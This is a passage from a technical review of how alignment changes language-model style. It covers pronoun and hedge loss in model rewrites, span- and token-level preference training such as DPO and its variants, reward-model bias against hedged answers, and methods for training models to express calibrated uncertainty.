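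The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. The models cut pronouns by 40–60% and determiners, such as "the" and "this", by 25–50%, and increased adjectives by 57–90%. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%. Correcting mistakes would not require deleting so many pronouns, and a student might not notice which words were gone.

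van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, found the same tendency in newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories under three different instructions. All three models reduced the proportion of function words and the use of "I" and similar pronouns, and they expanded contractions into full forms. The stories kept most of their meaning. On a scale where unrelated texts scored 0.22 for similarity, the rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 against the originals.

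Asking the models to preserve the author's voice shrank the changes by 32% but did not reverse them. The request reduced additions, such as dramatic phrasing, more than it reduced the loss of function words, contractions and first-person pronouns. Perhaps a dramatic phrase is easier for a model to detect as a change in voice than a slightly lower rate of "I".

Neither study tested base models, so some of the losses may not come from alignment. The choice of training answers could contribute. For example, *LIMA* excluded some first-person answers.

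### Recognizable style is not hedging or sycophancy

These studies show that much of a model's style is spread through its text, but they mainly measured what makes the text recognizable rather than how much it hedges, defers or flatters. Biber's features do include downtoners, which overlap with hedges because they are words that weaken a statement, such as "barely" and "nearly". Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used downtoners more than people did, while every version of Llama used them less. The aligned models therefore differed in their use of downtoners even though they shared a noun-heavy style. The Llama base models also used few downtoners, so alignment may not have caused the low rate in the aligned versions.

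Other work suggests that models hedge less than people in some kinds of writing. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that human texts contain more epistemic constructions (expressions of how certain the writer is) than model texts. This is also an average over many texts, and it doesn't show whether the expressions were appropriate where they occurred.

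The experiments are even less informative about sycophancy. Most of the models were continuing stories, writing news or editing essays, with no user whose opinion they could adopt. Sun and colleagues used chat prompts but did not test whether answers changed with the user's views. If a user repeats a myth about goldfish memory, "You are right about goldfish memory" endorses it and "You are wrong about goldfish memory" does not, but both replies have the same grammar and function words. Psychologists have studied function words as signs of social status, so these words may be more informative about deference, but none of the experiments measured deference.

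A model can also become more cautious in substance without using more hedges. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a chatbot. Heavy users' essays also had about half as many pronouns, but removing pronouns from an essay doesn't make it neutral.

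In one of the self-driving car essays, by contrast, Claude Haiku turned a tentative conclusion into a firm one by deleting a single word. The student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", and Haiku, which had instructions to correct only the grammar, removed "perhaps". This change would barely affect a count of words over 86 essays.

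## How does feedback on spans and tokens work, and what does it improve?

In standard RLHF and DPO, people judge whole answers, so the training data don't show which words they liked or disliked. Some researchers collect judgements on marked passages instead, and others use a model's own probabilities to focus training on certain tokens. Both approaches have produced answers that judges prefer. But training on small edits gives a model little direct information about habits that appear throughout an answer, and these studies hardly measured hedging, deference, sycophancy or tone.

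### Separate scores for separate faults

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, replaced the single reward model of RLHF with three. Their language model answered questions using passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked three kinds of fault in its answers, and the researchers trained one reward model for each kind.

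| Fault | Unit of text scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 if sound, −1 if faulty |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | +1 if sound, −1 if faulty |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A number learned from comparisons between answers |

The first two units reflect what annotators could agree on. When two annotators marked the same 300 answers, they rarely chose exactly the same span boundaries, but they agreed reasonably well on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant or a sentence contained a factual error.

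Missing information needed a score for the whole answer because an omission leaves no faulty words to mark. Annotators instead marked the sentences in the supplied passages that the answer should have used, much as people checking a translation use the source text to find omissions.

During reinforcement learning, each score goes to the last token of the unit it applies to. The reward at token t is

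rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tₖⱼ) · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log [P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / P_initial(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Here x is the question with its passages, y is the answer, Rₖ is the reward model for fault k, and wₖ is the weight of that fault. Tₖⱼ is the position where the j-th unit ends, and the indicator 1(…) equals 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The last term penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point.

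Human judges found fewer factual errors in the resulting answers than in those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF. They rated the answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. The overall advantage was smaller, as they judged the new model better in 30.5% of comparisons and worse in 24.5%. Part of the benefit may come from asking narrower questions. The reward model for completeness matched human judgments on 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for a reward model trained on overall preferences.

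Scoring small units also affected the length and accuracy of whole answers. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance score, which penalized irrelevant phrases, answers became about 76% longer because the model copied large amounts of text from the passages. When they removed the factual score, answers became shorter and contained more invented information.

### Rewriting one marked span at a time

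CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators highlight what they liked and disliked in a model's answers, then used the highlights to edit the answers instead of scoring them. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is an aligned model with 8 billion parameters. It answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers, with the relevant document in its prompt.

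Four annotators read the answers in pairs. They highlighted spans, ticked reasons for each highlight, and chose the better answer. The same language model then received its answer with one annotator's feedback and rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. If an annotator disliked three spans, this produced a chain of four versions:

a⁰ → a¹ → a² → a³

Each version differs from the one before it by one targeted revision. Training treats the later version in each neighbouring pair as the preferred answer, so the chain provides three minimal pairs. In total, 277 answers produced 1,303 edits. Annotators needed 455 seconds per pair of answers when they highlighted spans, only slightly more than the 419 seconds they needed when they only chose between the answers.

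Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, on the same scale as Cohen's kappa). Their agreement on exact spans was negligible, which CH-Wang and colleagues treat as information about the range of preferences a model should satisfy. Agreement was better in the study by Wu and colleagues, who compared judgements on fixed units of text and did not require matching boundaries.

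The researchers trained models on several kinds of pairs. Human judges compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts, and a GPT-4-based judge compared answers to 138. The table gives Elo ratings, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
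| Ordinary pairs of separate answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, a sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The 169-point gap between ordinary pairs and all stepwise edits means that the better model should win about 73% of comparisons. This gap is barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points. The 22-point gap between stepwise edits and full rewrites is not significant and corresponds to a win rate of only 53%. Edited answers were useful as training data, but the experiment doesn't show that dividing the revision into single steps helped.

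The highlights were also much longer than a few tokens, averaging roughly 79 words (about 115,000 words in 1,448 spans). Annotators could mark a single imprecise word, but they evidently often marked whole sentences or paragraphs. The language model could also edit beyond the highlighted words if the surrounding text needed to change. In CH-Wang and colleagues' example, it replaced a one-sentence remark about the toppings on a plate of nachos with two long sentences of explanation.

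We can't tell how many of the faults were matters of style. Annotators could choose from 19 reasons for disliking a span, and five concerned craft and style: too many options, confusing writing, repetition, wordiness, and an unsuitable tone or style. CH-Wang and colleagues report that annotators chose an average of 3.8 reasons per span, but not how often they chose each one. The improvement in Elo could therefore come mostly from better facts and more detail.

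Unlike scoring existing words, rewriting can repair an omission, provided someone notices it. Suppose an annotator marks the goldfish advice as incomplete, and the model adds "since goldfish remember things for months". The preferred version now contains the correction, so training can make it more probable.

### What DPO learns from a minimal pair

DPO trains a model on whole answers, but its reward can be written as a sum over tokens. Let π be the model in training and π_ref a fixed copy from before the training. DPO assigns an answer y to a question x the reward

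r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The constant β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point, and Z(x) depends only on the question. As in the comparison of base and aligned models, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over the answer's tokens:

r(x, y) = β Σₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)] + β log Z(x)

Call the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. DPO minimizes −log σ(m), where m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) is the margin between them and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Both answers respond to the same question, so Z(x) drops out of the margin. Training then changes the model's parameters in the direction

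β σ(−m) [Σₜ ∇ log π(y⁺ₜ | x, y⁺₁…y⁺ₜ₋₁) − Σₜ ∇ log π(y⁻ₜ | x, y⁻₁…y⁻ₜ₋₁)]

Each ∇ log π term is the parameter change that most quickly makes one token more probable. Training adds these terms for the preferred answer and subtracts them for the rejected one. The factor in front is the same for every token and shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers.

Suppose an annotator objects to the hedge in "Goldfish probably remember things for months", and the edited version drops "probably". If each word is one token, the terms combine as follows.

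| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Goldfish" after the question | "Goldfish" after the question | Cancels exactly |
| "remember" after "Goldfish" | "probably" after "Goldfish" | Raises "remember" and lowers "probably" |
| – | "remember" after "Goldfish probably" | Lowers "remember" after "probably" |
| "things" after "Goldfish remember" | "things" after "Goldfish probably remember" | Nearly cancels |
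| "for" and "months" | "for" and "months" | Nearly cancel |

The first row cancels because the model predicts the same token from the same text in both answers. A shared opening of any length cancels for the same reason. If the answers first differ after 200 tokens, all 200 drop out of both the margin and the update.

The two answers first differ in the second row. Increasing the log probability of a token v changes the raw score of each token j in proportion to 1(j = v) − π(j). Both answers have the same preceding text here, so the π(j) terms are identical and cancel. Training therefore directly raises the score of "remember" and lowers the score of "probably" by the same amount, and it doesn't directly change any other token's score at this position.

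The terms for words after the edit cancel only approximately. The model predicts "months" from two slightly different texts, so its activations and probabilities differ slightly. If the hedge has little effect on how the sentence continues, the two terms are nearly equal. But if each of 200 later words left 1% of its term uncancelled, and these remainders all pointed the same way, they would add up to two full terms, about as much as the edit itself contributes.

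Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *TAB-PO* that this kind of dilution is a problem for pairs of structured records that differ in only a few labels. They say standard DPO spreads much of its signal over brackets, field names and other formatting, when only the labels matter.

The per-token terms also don't measure how much people liked each word. The preference data determine which answer should score higher, and the formula divides the difference among the tokens in one convenient way. *Se-DPO* (2026) points out that this division is not unique. A researcher could move some reward from one token to the next without changing the answer's total.

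### Habits that both versions share

The cancellation limits what a model can learn from minimal pairs. Suppose both versions of an answer contain the noun-heavy phrasing and participial clauses typical of aligned models, and the annotator only removes one "probably". The shared grammar gets no direct training signal before the edit and very little after it. Collecting more such pairs would directly train the model to drop the hedge, but not to write shorter sentences.

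With ordinary pairs of separately written answers, DPO can learn properties that nobody marked. If people tend to prefer answers with shorter sentences, the preferred answers will have shorter sentences on average, and DPO can learn this from many pairs even if no annotator mentions sentence length. Whole-answer feedback is imprecise, however, so DPO can also learn a habit that people don't care about but that happens to accompany something they like.

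In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, the same language model wrote both the original answers and the edits, so the edited spans probably kept much the same grammar. A human editor might introduce a different style, but only in the spans they rewrote.

The probabilities of the shared text can still change, because the same parameters contribute to predictions at every position. Lowering the probability of "probably" after "Goldfish" will usually change other predictions as well. Developers rely on this, since they want the model to drop unnecessary hedges about hamsters too, but it can also affect words that nobody meant to change. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses a simplified model in which only the output layer learns and the two answers differ only at the last token. In this model, the longer the answers' shared opening, the more likely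 their probabilities are to rise or fall together.

Such a joint fall can still lower the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the margin. Suppose the preferred word's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1, while the rejected word's falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The difference between their log probabilities grows by about 1.6, even though the preferred word is now half as likely. Fodeh and colleagues describe this as erosion of the preferred tokens, and their method adds a term that protects the preferred tokens the model is unsure of.

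CH-Wang and colleagues found that plain DPO on their stepwise pairs could make the model degenerate catastrophically, so they eventually used APO-down, a variant designed for very similar answers, for every kind of edited pair. The exact cancellation described above applies to plain DPO and may not hold for the models their judges rated. They also suggest that some intermediate versions may be worse than the originals because a partly edited answer is inconsistent in style.

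Other methods deliberately alter the cancellation. *TD-DPO*, the method for sycophantic replies, reduces the weight of shared words in the rejected reply but not in the preferred one. The shared opening then no longer cancels, so training directly makes it more probable. *GAW-PO* (2026) compares the gradient term ∇ log π of each rejected token with those of preferred answers. If suppressing the token would counteract training on the preferred answers, the method penalizes it less. This protects useful shared wording, but presumably also any habit the preferred answers have in common.

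### Labelling phrases or labelling every word

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that labels on individual tokens worked much worse than labels on longer spans, so a developer who finds longer spans imprecise may not get better results by labelling every token.

In one method, GPT-4o writes a critique of an answer, then uses the critique to list good and poor phrases in the answer. Each token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and all others get 0. A smaller model learns to produce such critiques and labels, and its labels serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

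One task was to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers measured success partly with ROUGE-L, which compares a summary with a human-written one by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both.

| Source of the reward | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No reward (SFT only) | 0.195 |
| Labels on individual tokens | 0.196 |
| Phrases, with full weight only for nouns and verbs | 0.237 |
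| Phrases, with weight falling from first token to last | 0.253 |
| One score for the whole summary | 0.262 |
| Phrases marked through human feedback, equal weight | 0.286 |
| Phrases marked by GPT-4o, equal weight | 0.291 |

The token-by-token version labelled about 70% of tokens, mostly verbs and function words. Wang and colleagues conclude that these labels added noise. The phrase method labelled only about 30% of tokens. The median length was 7.5 tokens for good phrases and 6 for poor ones, far shorter than the human highlights in the span-editing study.

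Function words within the marked phrases seem to matter. When the researchers reduced the weight of everything except nouns and verbs in those phrases, the score fell from 0.291 to 0.237, though they attribute this partly to mistakes in classifying the words. The drop suggests that training on function words was a smaller problem with token labels than requiring someone to judge each one separately, since an individual "of" is neither good nor bad by itself.

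A label of +1 or −1 on one instance can't express "fewer of these overall", which is a serious obstacle for any property defined by frequency, such as the overuse of participial clauses. A score for the whole answer could express this. Wu and colleagues used such a score for missing information.

Omissions are also a problem for phrase labels. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear that publishers will reject a manuscript. The phrases labelled as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", neither of which expresses that fear. The instructions allowed GPT-4o to mark words that more important content could replace, so the labels penalize these phrases for content the summary lacks.

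The phrase method also beat ordinary RLHF on programming and general questions, but this depended on GPT-4o critiquing each answer before labelling its phrases. Without the critiques, the trained model scored 28.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 32.4 for ordinary RLHF and 34.7 for the full method. Training on poor phrase labels can therefore be worse than training on a single score for the whole answer.

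Good labels are also harder to produce for ordinary prose than for code. Of the tokens that the smaller model labelled as poor, GPT-4o had given the same label to 84% for programs and 46% for general questions. For general questions, the smaller model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had labelled as poor.

### Selecting tokens without annotators

Other methods start from ordinary preference pairs, without marked spans, and use probabilities to choose which tokens to train on.

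Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, keep only the tokens to which the model gives a below-average probability, where the average is taken over the answer. The reasoning is that predictable tokens have little to teach. By the chain rule,

‖∇ log π(yₜ)‖ = ‖∇π(yₜ)‖ / π(yₜ)

The term tends to be large when the probability in the denominator is small, and the researchers found a strong correlation between the two during training. If "22" is split into two tokens, the first "2" may be uncertain while the second is easy to guess, so the rule keeps only the first.

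They mainly applied the rule to SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages over the tokens of each answer. Because of this averaging, the cancellation described above is slightly incomplete when the answers differ in length. If the preferred answer has 22 tokens and the rejected one has 23, each token of a shared opening has weight 1/22 in one and 1/23 in the other, so about 4% of its term remains.

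The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed competitor. The rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Model | All tokens | Below-average probability | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7 billion parameters) | 27.1% | 28.9% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3-Base (8 billion) | 27.0% | 28.3% | 24.0% |
| Mistral-Instruct (7 billion) | 37.0% | 39.1% | Not tested |
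| Llama-3-Instruct (8 billion) | 48.8% | 49.1% | Not tested |

The improvements over using all tokens are small, given that the unadjusted win rates have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. For Llama-3-Base, the unadjusted win rate rose by 7 points, but the answers also became about 52% longer, and adjusting for length reduced the gain to 1.3 points. With plain DPO instead of SimPO, the gains were larger, at 5.2 points for Mistral-Base and 4.0 for Llama-3-Base.

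The comparison with random tokens is more convincing because it shows that the choice of tokens matters. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why random selection brings no improvement. It proves that, for a length-averaged form of DPO, the average reward over a random set of positions equals the full reward in expectation. Random selection therefore adds variation without favouring more informative tokens.

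The rule kept about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45–49% by the end, spread almost evenly from the beginning of answers to the end. It can also keep function words, since a "the" with a probability of 0.3 would usually count as uncertain. The experiment shows that a model can learn preferences from fewer than half the tokens, which is a much weaker result than finding that preferences depend on a handful of words.

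Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, selects tokens by comparing the model with a reference model. For a token in the preferred answer, the score is

s(yₜ) = log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

A token in a preferred answer scores high when the reference model assigns it a higher probability than the model in training does. For rejected answers the sign is reversed, so a token scores high when the reference model assigns it a lower probability. Training uses only the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. Dong tested this method, called Selective-DPO, on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests for which a language model judges the answers.

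| Method | Reference model | Win rate, 0.5-billion model | Win rate, 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The model before preference training | 13.4% | 16.6% |
| Selective-DPO | Aligned model of the same size | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| Distillation from a larger model | 10 or 33 billion parameters | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| Selective-DPO | 10 or 33 billion parameters | 22.5% | 26.9% |

Most of the improvement comes with the much larger reference model. With a reference the same size as the trained model, Selective-DPO gained only 1.1 and 1.3 points over DPO, and some of that may come from the better reference rather than from selection. Dong also varied the share of tokens selected when training the smaller model with the large reference. The win rate was 18.7% with the top 20% of tokens, 22.5% with 40% and 19.3% with 80%. If the useful information sat in a few tokens, cutting from 40% to 20% should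 have lowered the win rate less.

Researchers have tried many other ways of weighting tokens. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), for example, uses the attention a model gives them. These weights are meant to improve training. A token can get a high weight because it is surprising or because two models disagree about it, which doesn't show that a reader would find it too deferential or too warm.

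### What the benchmarks measure

The main tests in this research don't measure hedging, deference, sycophancy or tone separately. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a language model judges which answer is better overall, and MT-Bench scores conversations of several turns. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human summary, and the programming tests check whether code works. The human judges in the span-editing study also gave overall preferences.

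Tone and hedging can influence an overall preference, but the result doesn't show by how much. Raghavendra and colleagues found that GPT-4o's judgements strongly favoured chatbot style, so a higher win rate might reflect a more agreeable manner, or even more flattery, as well as better content.

Dong offers slight evidence that style was involved. He observes that his method, like other forms of DPO, does well on subjective qualities such as response style, but that it lowered the model's score on the instruction-following test IFEval. He suspects that training focused too much on subjective preferences. He did not measure which aspects of style changed.

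Of these studies, the 2023 work by Wu and colleagues comes closest to measuring tone, with a test of toxicity. They had GPT-2, an early language model, continue sentences from the web that tend to lead to offensive text. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the text after each new sentence, and the reward for a sentence was how much it lowered that score. This reduced toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, while a single score for the whole text reduced it only to 0.130. Sentence-level feedback can evidently help with an offensive tone, which often comes from identifiable words, but warmth and formality may be harder to assign to particular sentences.

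The span-editing data contain labels related to hedging and sycophancy. Annotators could mark a span as liked because it acknowledged uncertainty or corrected their question. But they marked only 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones, and the method rewrote only the disliked spans.

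## Can hedging be marked and trained phrase by phrase?

Of the four properties, the case for localization in short spans is strongest for hedging. A hedge is often a single word that an annotator can highlight, and researchers have trained models to attach hedging phrases to individual claims. But whether a hedge is appropriate depends on how confident the model is and whether the claim is true, and a reader can't determine either from the highlighted words alone.

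### Cues and their scope

*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a contest for programs that detect uncertainty in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. Linguists first annotated the texts by hand. In the biology papers, they marked each hedge's cue, the smallest unit that expresses the doubt, and its scope, the largest stretch of text that the doubt covers.

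Most cues are single words, such as "may", "suggest", "likely" and "or", but some are phrases. A medical report might say that a thickened bladder wall "raises the question of" an infection. Neither "raises" nor "question" expresses doubt by itself, so the annotators marked each such phrase as one cue.

The scope of a hedge depends on grammar. For a verb or auxiliary, it usually runs from the cue to the end of the clause or sentence. In "Goldfish may remember things for months, but they need a large tank", the cue is "may" and the scope is "may remember things for months". The sentence still states as fact that goldfish need a large tank. A developer correcting a hedge needs to know both the cue and the scope, because the cue is the word to change and the scope shows which claim the change affects.

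In the contest's first task, programs only had to decide whether a sentence contained any uncertainty. In the second, they had to find each cue and its scope, which Farkas and colleagues considered more complicated. According to the University of Szeged's *CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* page, 22 teams attempted the first task on biology papers and 13 attempted the second. A scope counted as correct only if the program matched the cue and both boundaries exactly, so programs could not score higher on scopes than on exact cues. This rule made the second task look somewhat harder than it was, since even wrongly including a citation at the end of a scope counted as an error.

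In the Wikipedia text, the annotators marked "weasel" expressions, which make a statement sound important while leaving it vague or unsupported. Farkas and colleagues warn that typical weasel words can be justified in context, and they deliberately included passages where such words were harmless. *You Should Probably Read This* (Katerenchuk, 2024) reports a new top score for finding the uncertain Wikipedia sentences, with a model that uses each word and its part of speech.

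### Hedges without a clear cue

People can also express doubt in ways that a list of cue words would miss or misjudge.

| Form | Example | Problem for a list of cues |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | If the experiments were sound, goldfish remember things for months. | "If" also appears in advice that expresses no doubt, such as "If you have room, buy a larger tank." |
| Attribution | Live Science reports that goldfish remember things for months. | Naming a source can add authority or keep the speaker from endorsing the claim. |
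| Ordering | "The effect is real, but the study was small" or "The study was small, but the effect is real" | Both versions contain the same words, but the first ends on the doubt. |
| Silence | The answer recommends a tank and doesn't mention memory. | There is nothing to mark. |

Vague attributions are easier to catch than named sources. In "Some people claim", for example, the contest's guidelines treated "some people" as a cue.

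Leaving out a hedge can also have the opposite effect, because readers may take an unhedged claim to be certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the beginning of a chatbot's answer. The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it began with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain it's", and about 10% of the time when it began with a weakener, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They relied on plain statements about as often as on those with strengtheners.

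An overconfident answer may therefore contain no word that an annotator could delete. Its fault, like a missing correction, is something left out.

### How reward models score hedges

Even if a developer marks hedges correctly, later training could remove them, because reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. Zhou and colleagues tested an early open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on 183 questions about capital cities. The responses were only opening phrases such as "I think it's", so the scores reflected wording, not correctness. Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengtheners (phrases expressing certainty) 0.82 and weakeners (phrases expressing doubt) −1.86.

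The researchers found a much smaller difference in the human judgements used to train this reward model, where weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. These texts also differed in other ways, so people may sometimes have rejected a hedged answer because its content was worse.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, with the same answers worded either as "The answer is ..." or as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6 percentage points, although a good reward model should prefer even a hedged correct answer to an incorrect one.

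They then tried to remove the bias from inside the models. A reward model converts a text into a list of activations, h, and computes its score from them. The researchers averaged the activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, and used the difference to define a direction p of length 1. Before computing each score, they removed the part of h that lay along this direction:

h_corrected = h − α(p · h)p

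The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes that part completely. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when the correct answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Loss before correction | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
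| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The DeBERTa model, the one Zhou and colleagues had tested, lost less accuracy than the four newer models, but it started out worse at recognizing correct answers and so had less accuracy to lose. The correction changed the newer models' accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test, by at most 0.6 points.

The correction also made the models' preferences more sensible. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the direct form of the correct answer more than 98% of the time, whether or not it could identify that answer when nothing was hedged. After the correction, it did so 65.4% of the time when it could identify the answer and 33.7% when it could not. The model evidently contained some information about its own reliability, which the bias against hedging had hidden.

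Removing one direction almost eliminated the average loss, so the bias was fairly compact in the model's representation. Fein and colleagues found no similarly simple correction for agreement with a user's false belief. Even for confidence, too strong a correction can remove useful information. In another test, they added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and removed the directions associated with those labels. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the model's preferred label and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1.

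### Teaching a model to choose a hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained aligned models to choose hedges that match their own confidence. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, needs no information about which answers are correct. It has five steps, followed by training:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from the model. The researchers used ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions.
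2. Split each answer into separate assertions. They skipped this step for their training data, since at least 98% of the short answers contained only one.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each assertion as the share of the other sampled answers that do not contradict it.
4. Attach a hedge that people commonly associate with that level of confidence.
5. Join the hedged assertions into a new answer.

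The researchers then used SFT to train the model to imitate the new answers. Here is what steps 3 and 4 could produce if the question were how long goldfish remember things, with invented samples:

| Sampled answer | Times sampled | Other answers that agree | Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 7 | 6 of 9 | 0.67 | "likely" |
| Three seconds | 2 | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | "almost impossible" |
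| One day | 1 | 0 of 9 | 0 | "impossible" |

All ten answers go into the training data. The aim is for the model to keep giving each answer about as often as before, but with a suitable hedge.

To test the result, Eikema and colleagues compared how decisive each assertion sounded with how confident the model was. For an answer with assertions a, the score is

F = 1 − average of |D(a) − C(a)|

where D is decisiveness and C is confidence, both between 0 and 1. They averaged the scores within bands of confidence and then across the bands. A final score of 1 means that the hedges match the model's confidence perfectly, and 0.5 means that they are unrelated to it.

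The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored 0.52 before training and 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty. After training, it scored 0.78, and it did almost as well on two other sets of questions. The share of correct answers fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

The exact wording of the hedges mattered little. A version of the model trained on a different list, including "maybe" and "good chance", scored 0.80, and one trained to predict its confidence as a number scored 0.81. A version that put the hedge in a separate sentence after the answer, such as "It is likely", scored 0.73, still far better than the original model. The hedge can therefore be a distinct phrase that a developer adds or replaces without rewriting the claim.

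The trained model attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to more than half of its answers on the main test. Low confidence was reasonable, since only about 22% of its answers were correct, but some of the answers would sound odd in conversation. "I don't know" would usually be clearer than naming a film's director and adding that this is impossible.

### Hedging one claim among many

Long answers are harder, because a model may know some of the facts and not others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, tested this by asking for a paragraph covering particular facts, such as a film's director, cast and release date. They also asked about each fact separately, five times, and counted it as known if the model was right at least once.

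The researchers told ten models to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. Every model did so for less than 10% of the facts it didn't know. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with SFT and DPO on examples that expressed uncertainty. The table shows the trained model's results on the long answers.

| Training examples | Unknown facts hedged | Known facts stated correctly | Hedges that fell on unknown facts | All facts handled correctly |
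|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 81.6% | 41.2% | 50.7% |
| Short answers | 13.4% | 73.7% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Short and long answers | 34.2% | 65.7% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| Long answers | 40.7% | 57.6% | 59.6% | 51.1% |

The last column counts known facts the model stated correctly and unknown facts it hedged. Training on long answers made the model hedge far more of the facts it didn't know but also state fewer known facts correctly, so this column barely changed. About 40% of the model's hedges were on facts it knew.

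The model learned to use hedging phrases more readily than it learned where to put them. This problem was even clearer when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead of training the model. On short questions, one set of examples led it to hedge 92.1% of unknown facts but state only 13.9% of known ones correctly.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes CURE, a method that uses numbers instead of hedging words. The model first reasons about the question, then lists separate claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. After teaching it this format, the researchers checked the claims against retrieved evidence and had another model correct the confidence scores and the reasoning behind them. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the corrected version. Both versions made the same claims, so the training focused on confidence, much as a minimal pair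 focuses it on the edited span.

Next, they used reinforcement learning to make more of the claims correct. They applied the rewards only to the tokens that expressed the claims and excluded those that expressed confidence. This separation was important. When they tried to train accuracy and confidence together, the reward for each claim was

z + [1 − (z − p)²] − ε

where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, p is the stated confidence, and ε is a fixed cost for making a claim. About 95% of the model's confidence scores then rose above 0.9, regardless of whether the claims were correct.

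A calculation shows why this could happen. If 90% of the claims are correct, a model that gives every claim a confidence of 0.9 scores only 0.09 worse per claim, on average, than one with perfect confidence scores. The model can gain much more by making another claim correct. Liu and Wang also point out that this kind of training compares whole answers that make different claims, so differences in accuracy tend to obscure differences in the quality of the confidence scores.

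With the separate stages, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 84.4% accuracy on FactBench, a test of factual accuracy in long answers. The chance that a correct claim received a higher confidence score than an incorrect one rose from 54% to 67% (guessing would give 50%), but many incorrect claims still scored higher than correct ones.

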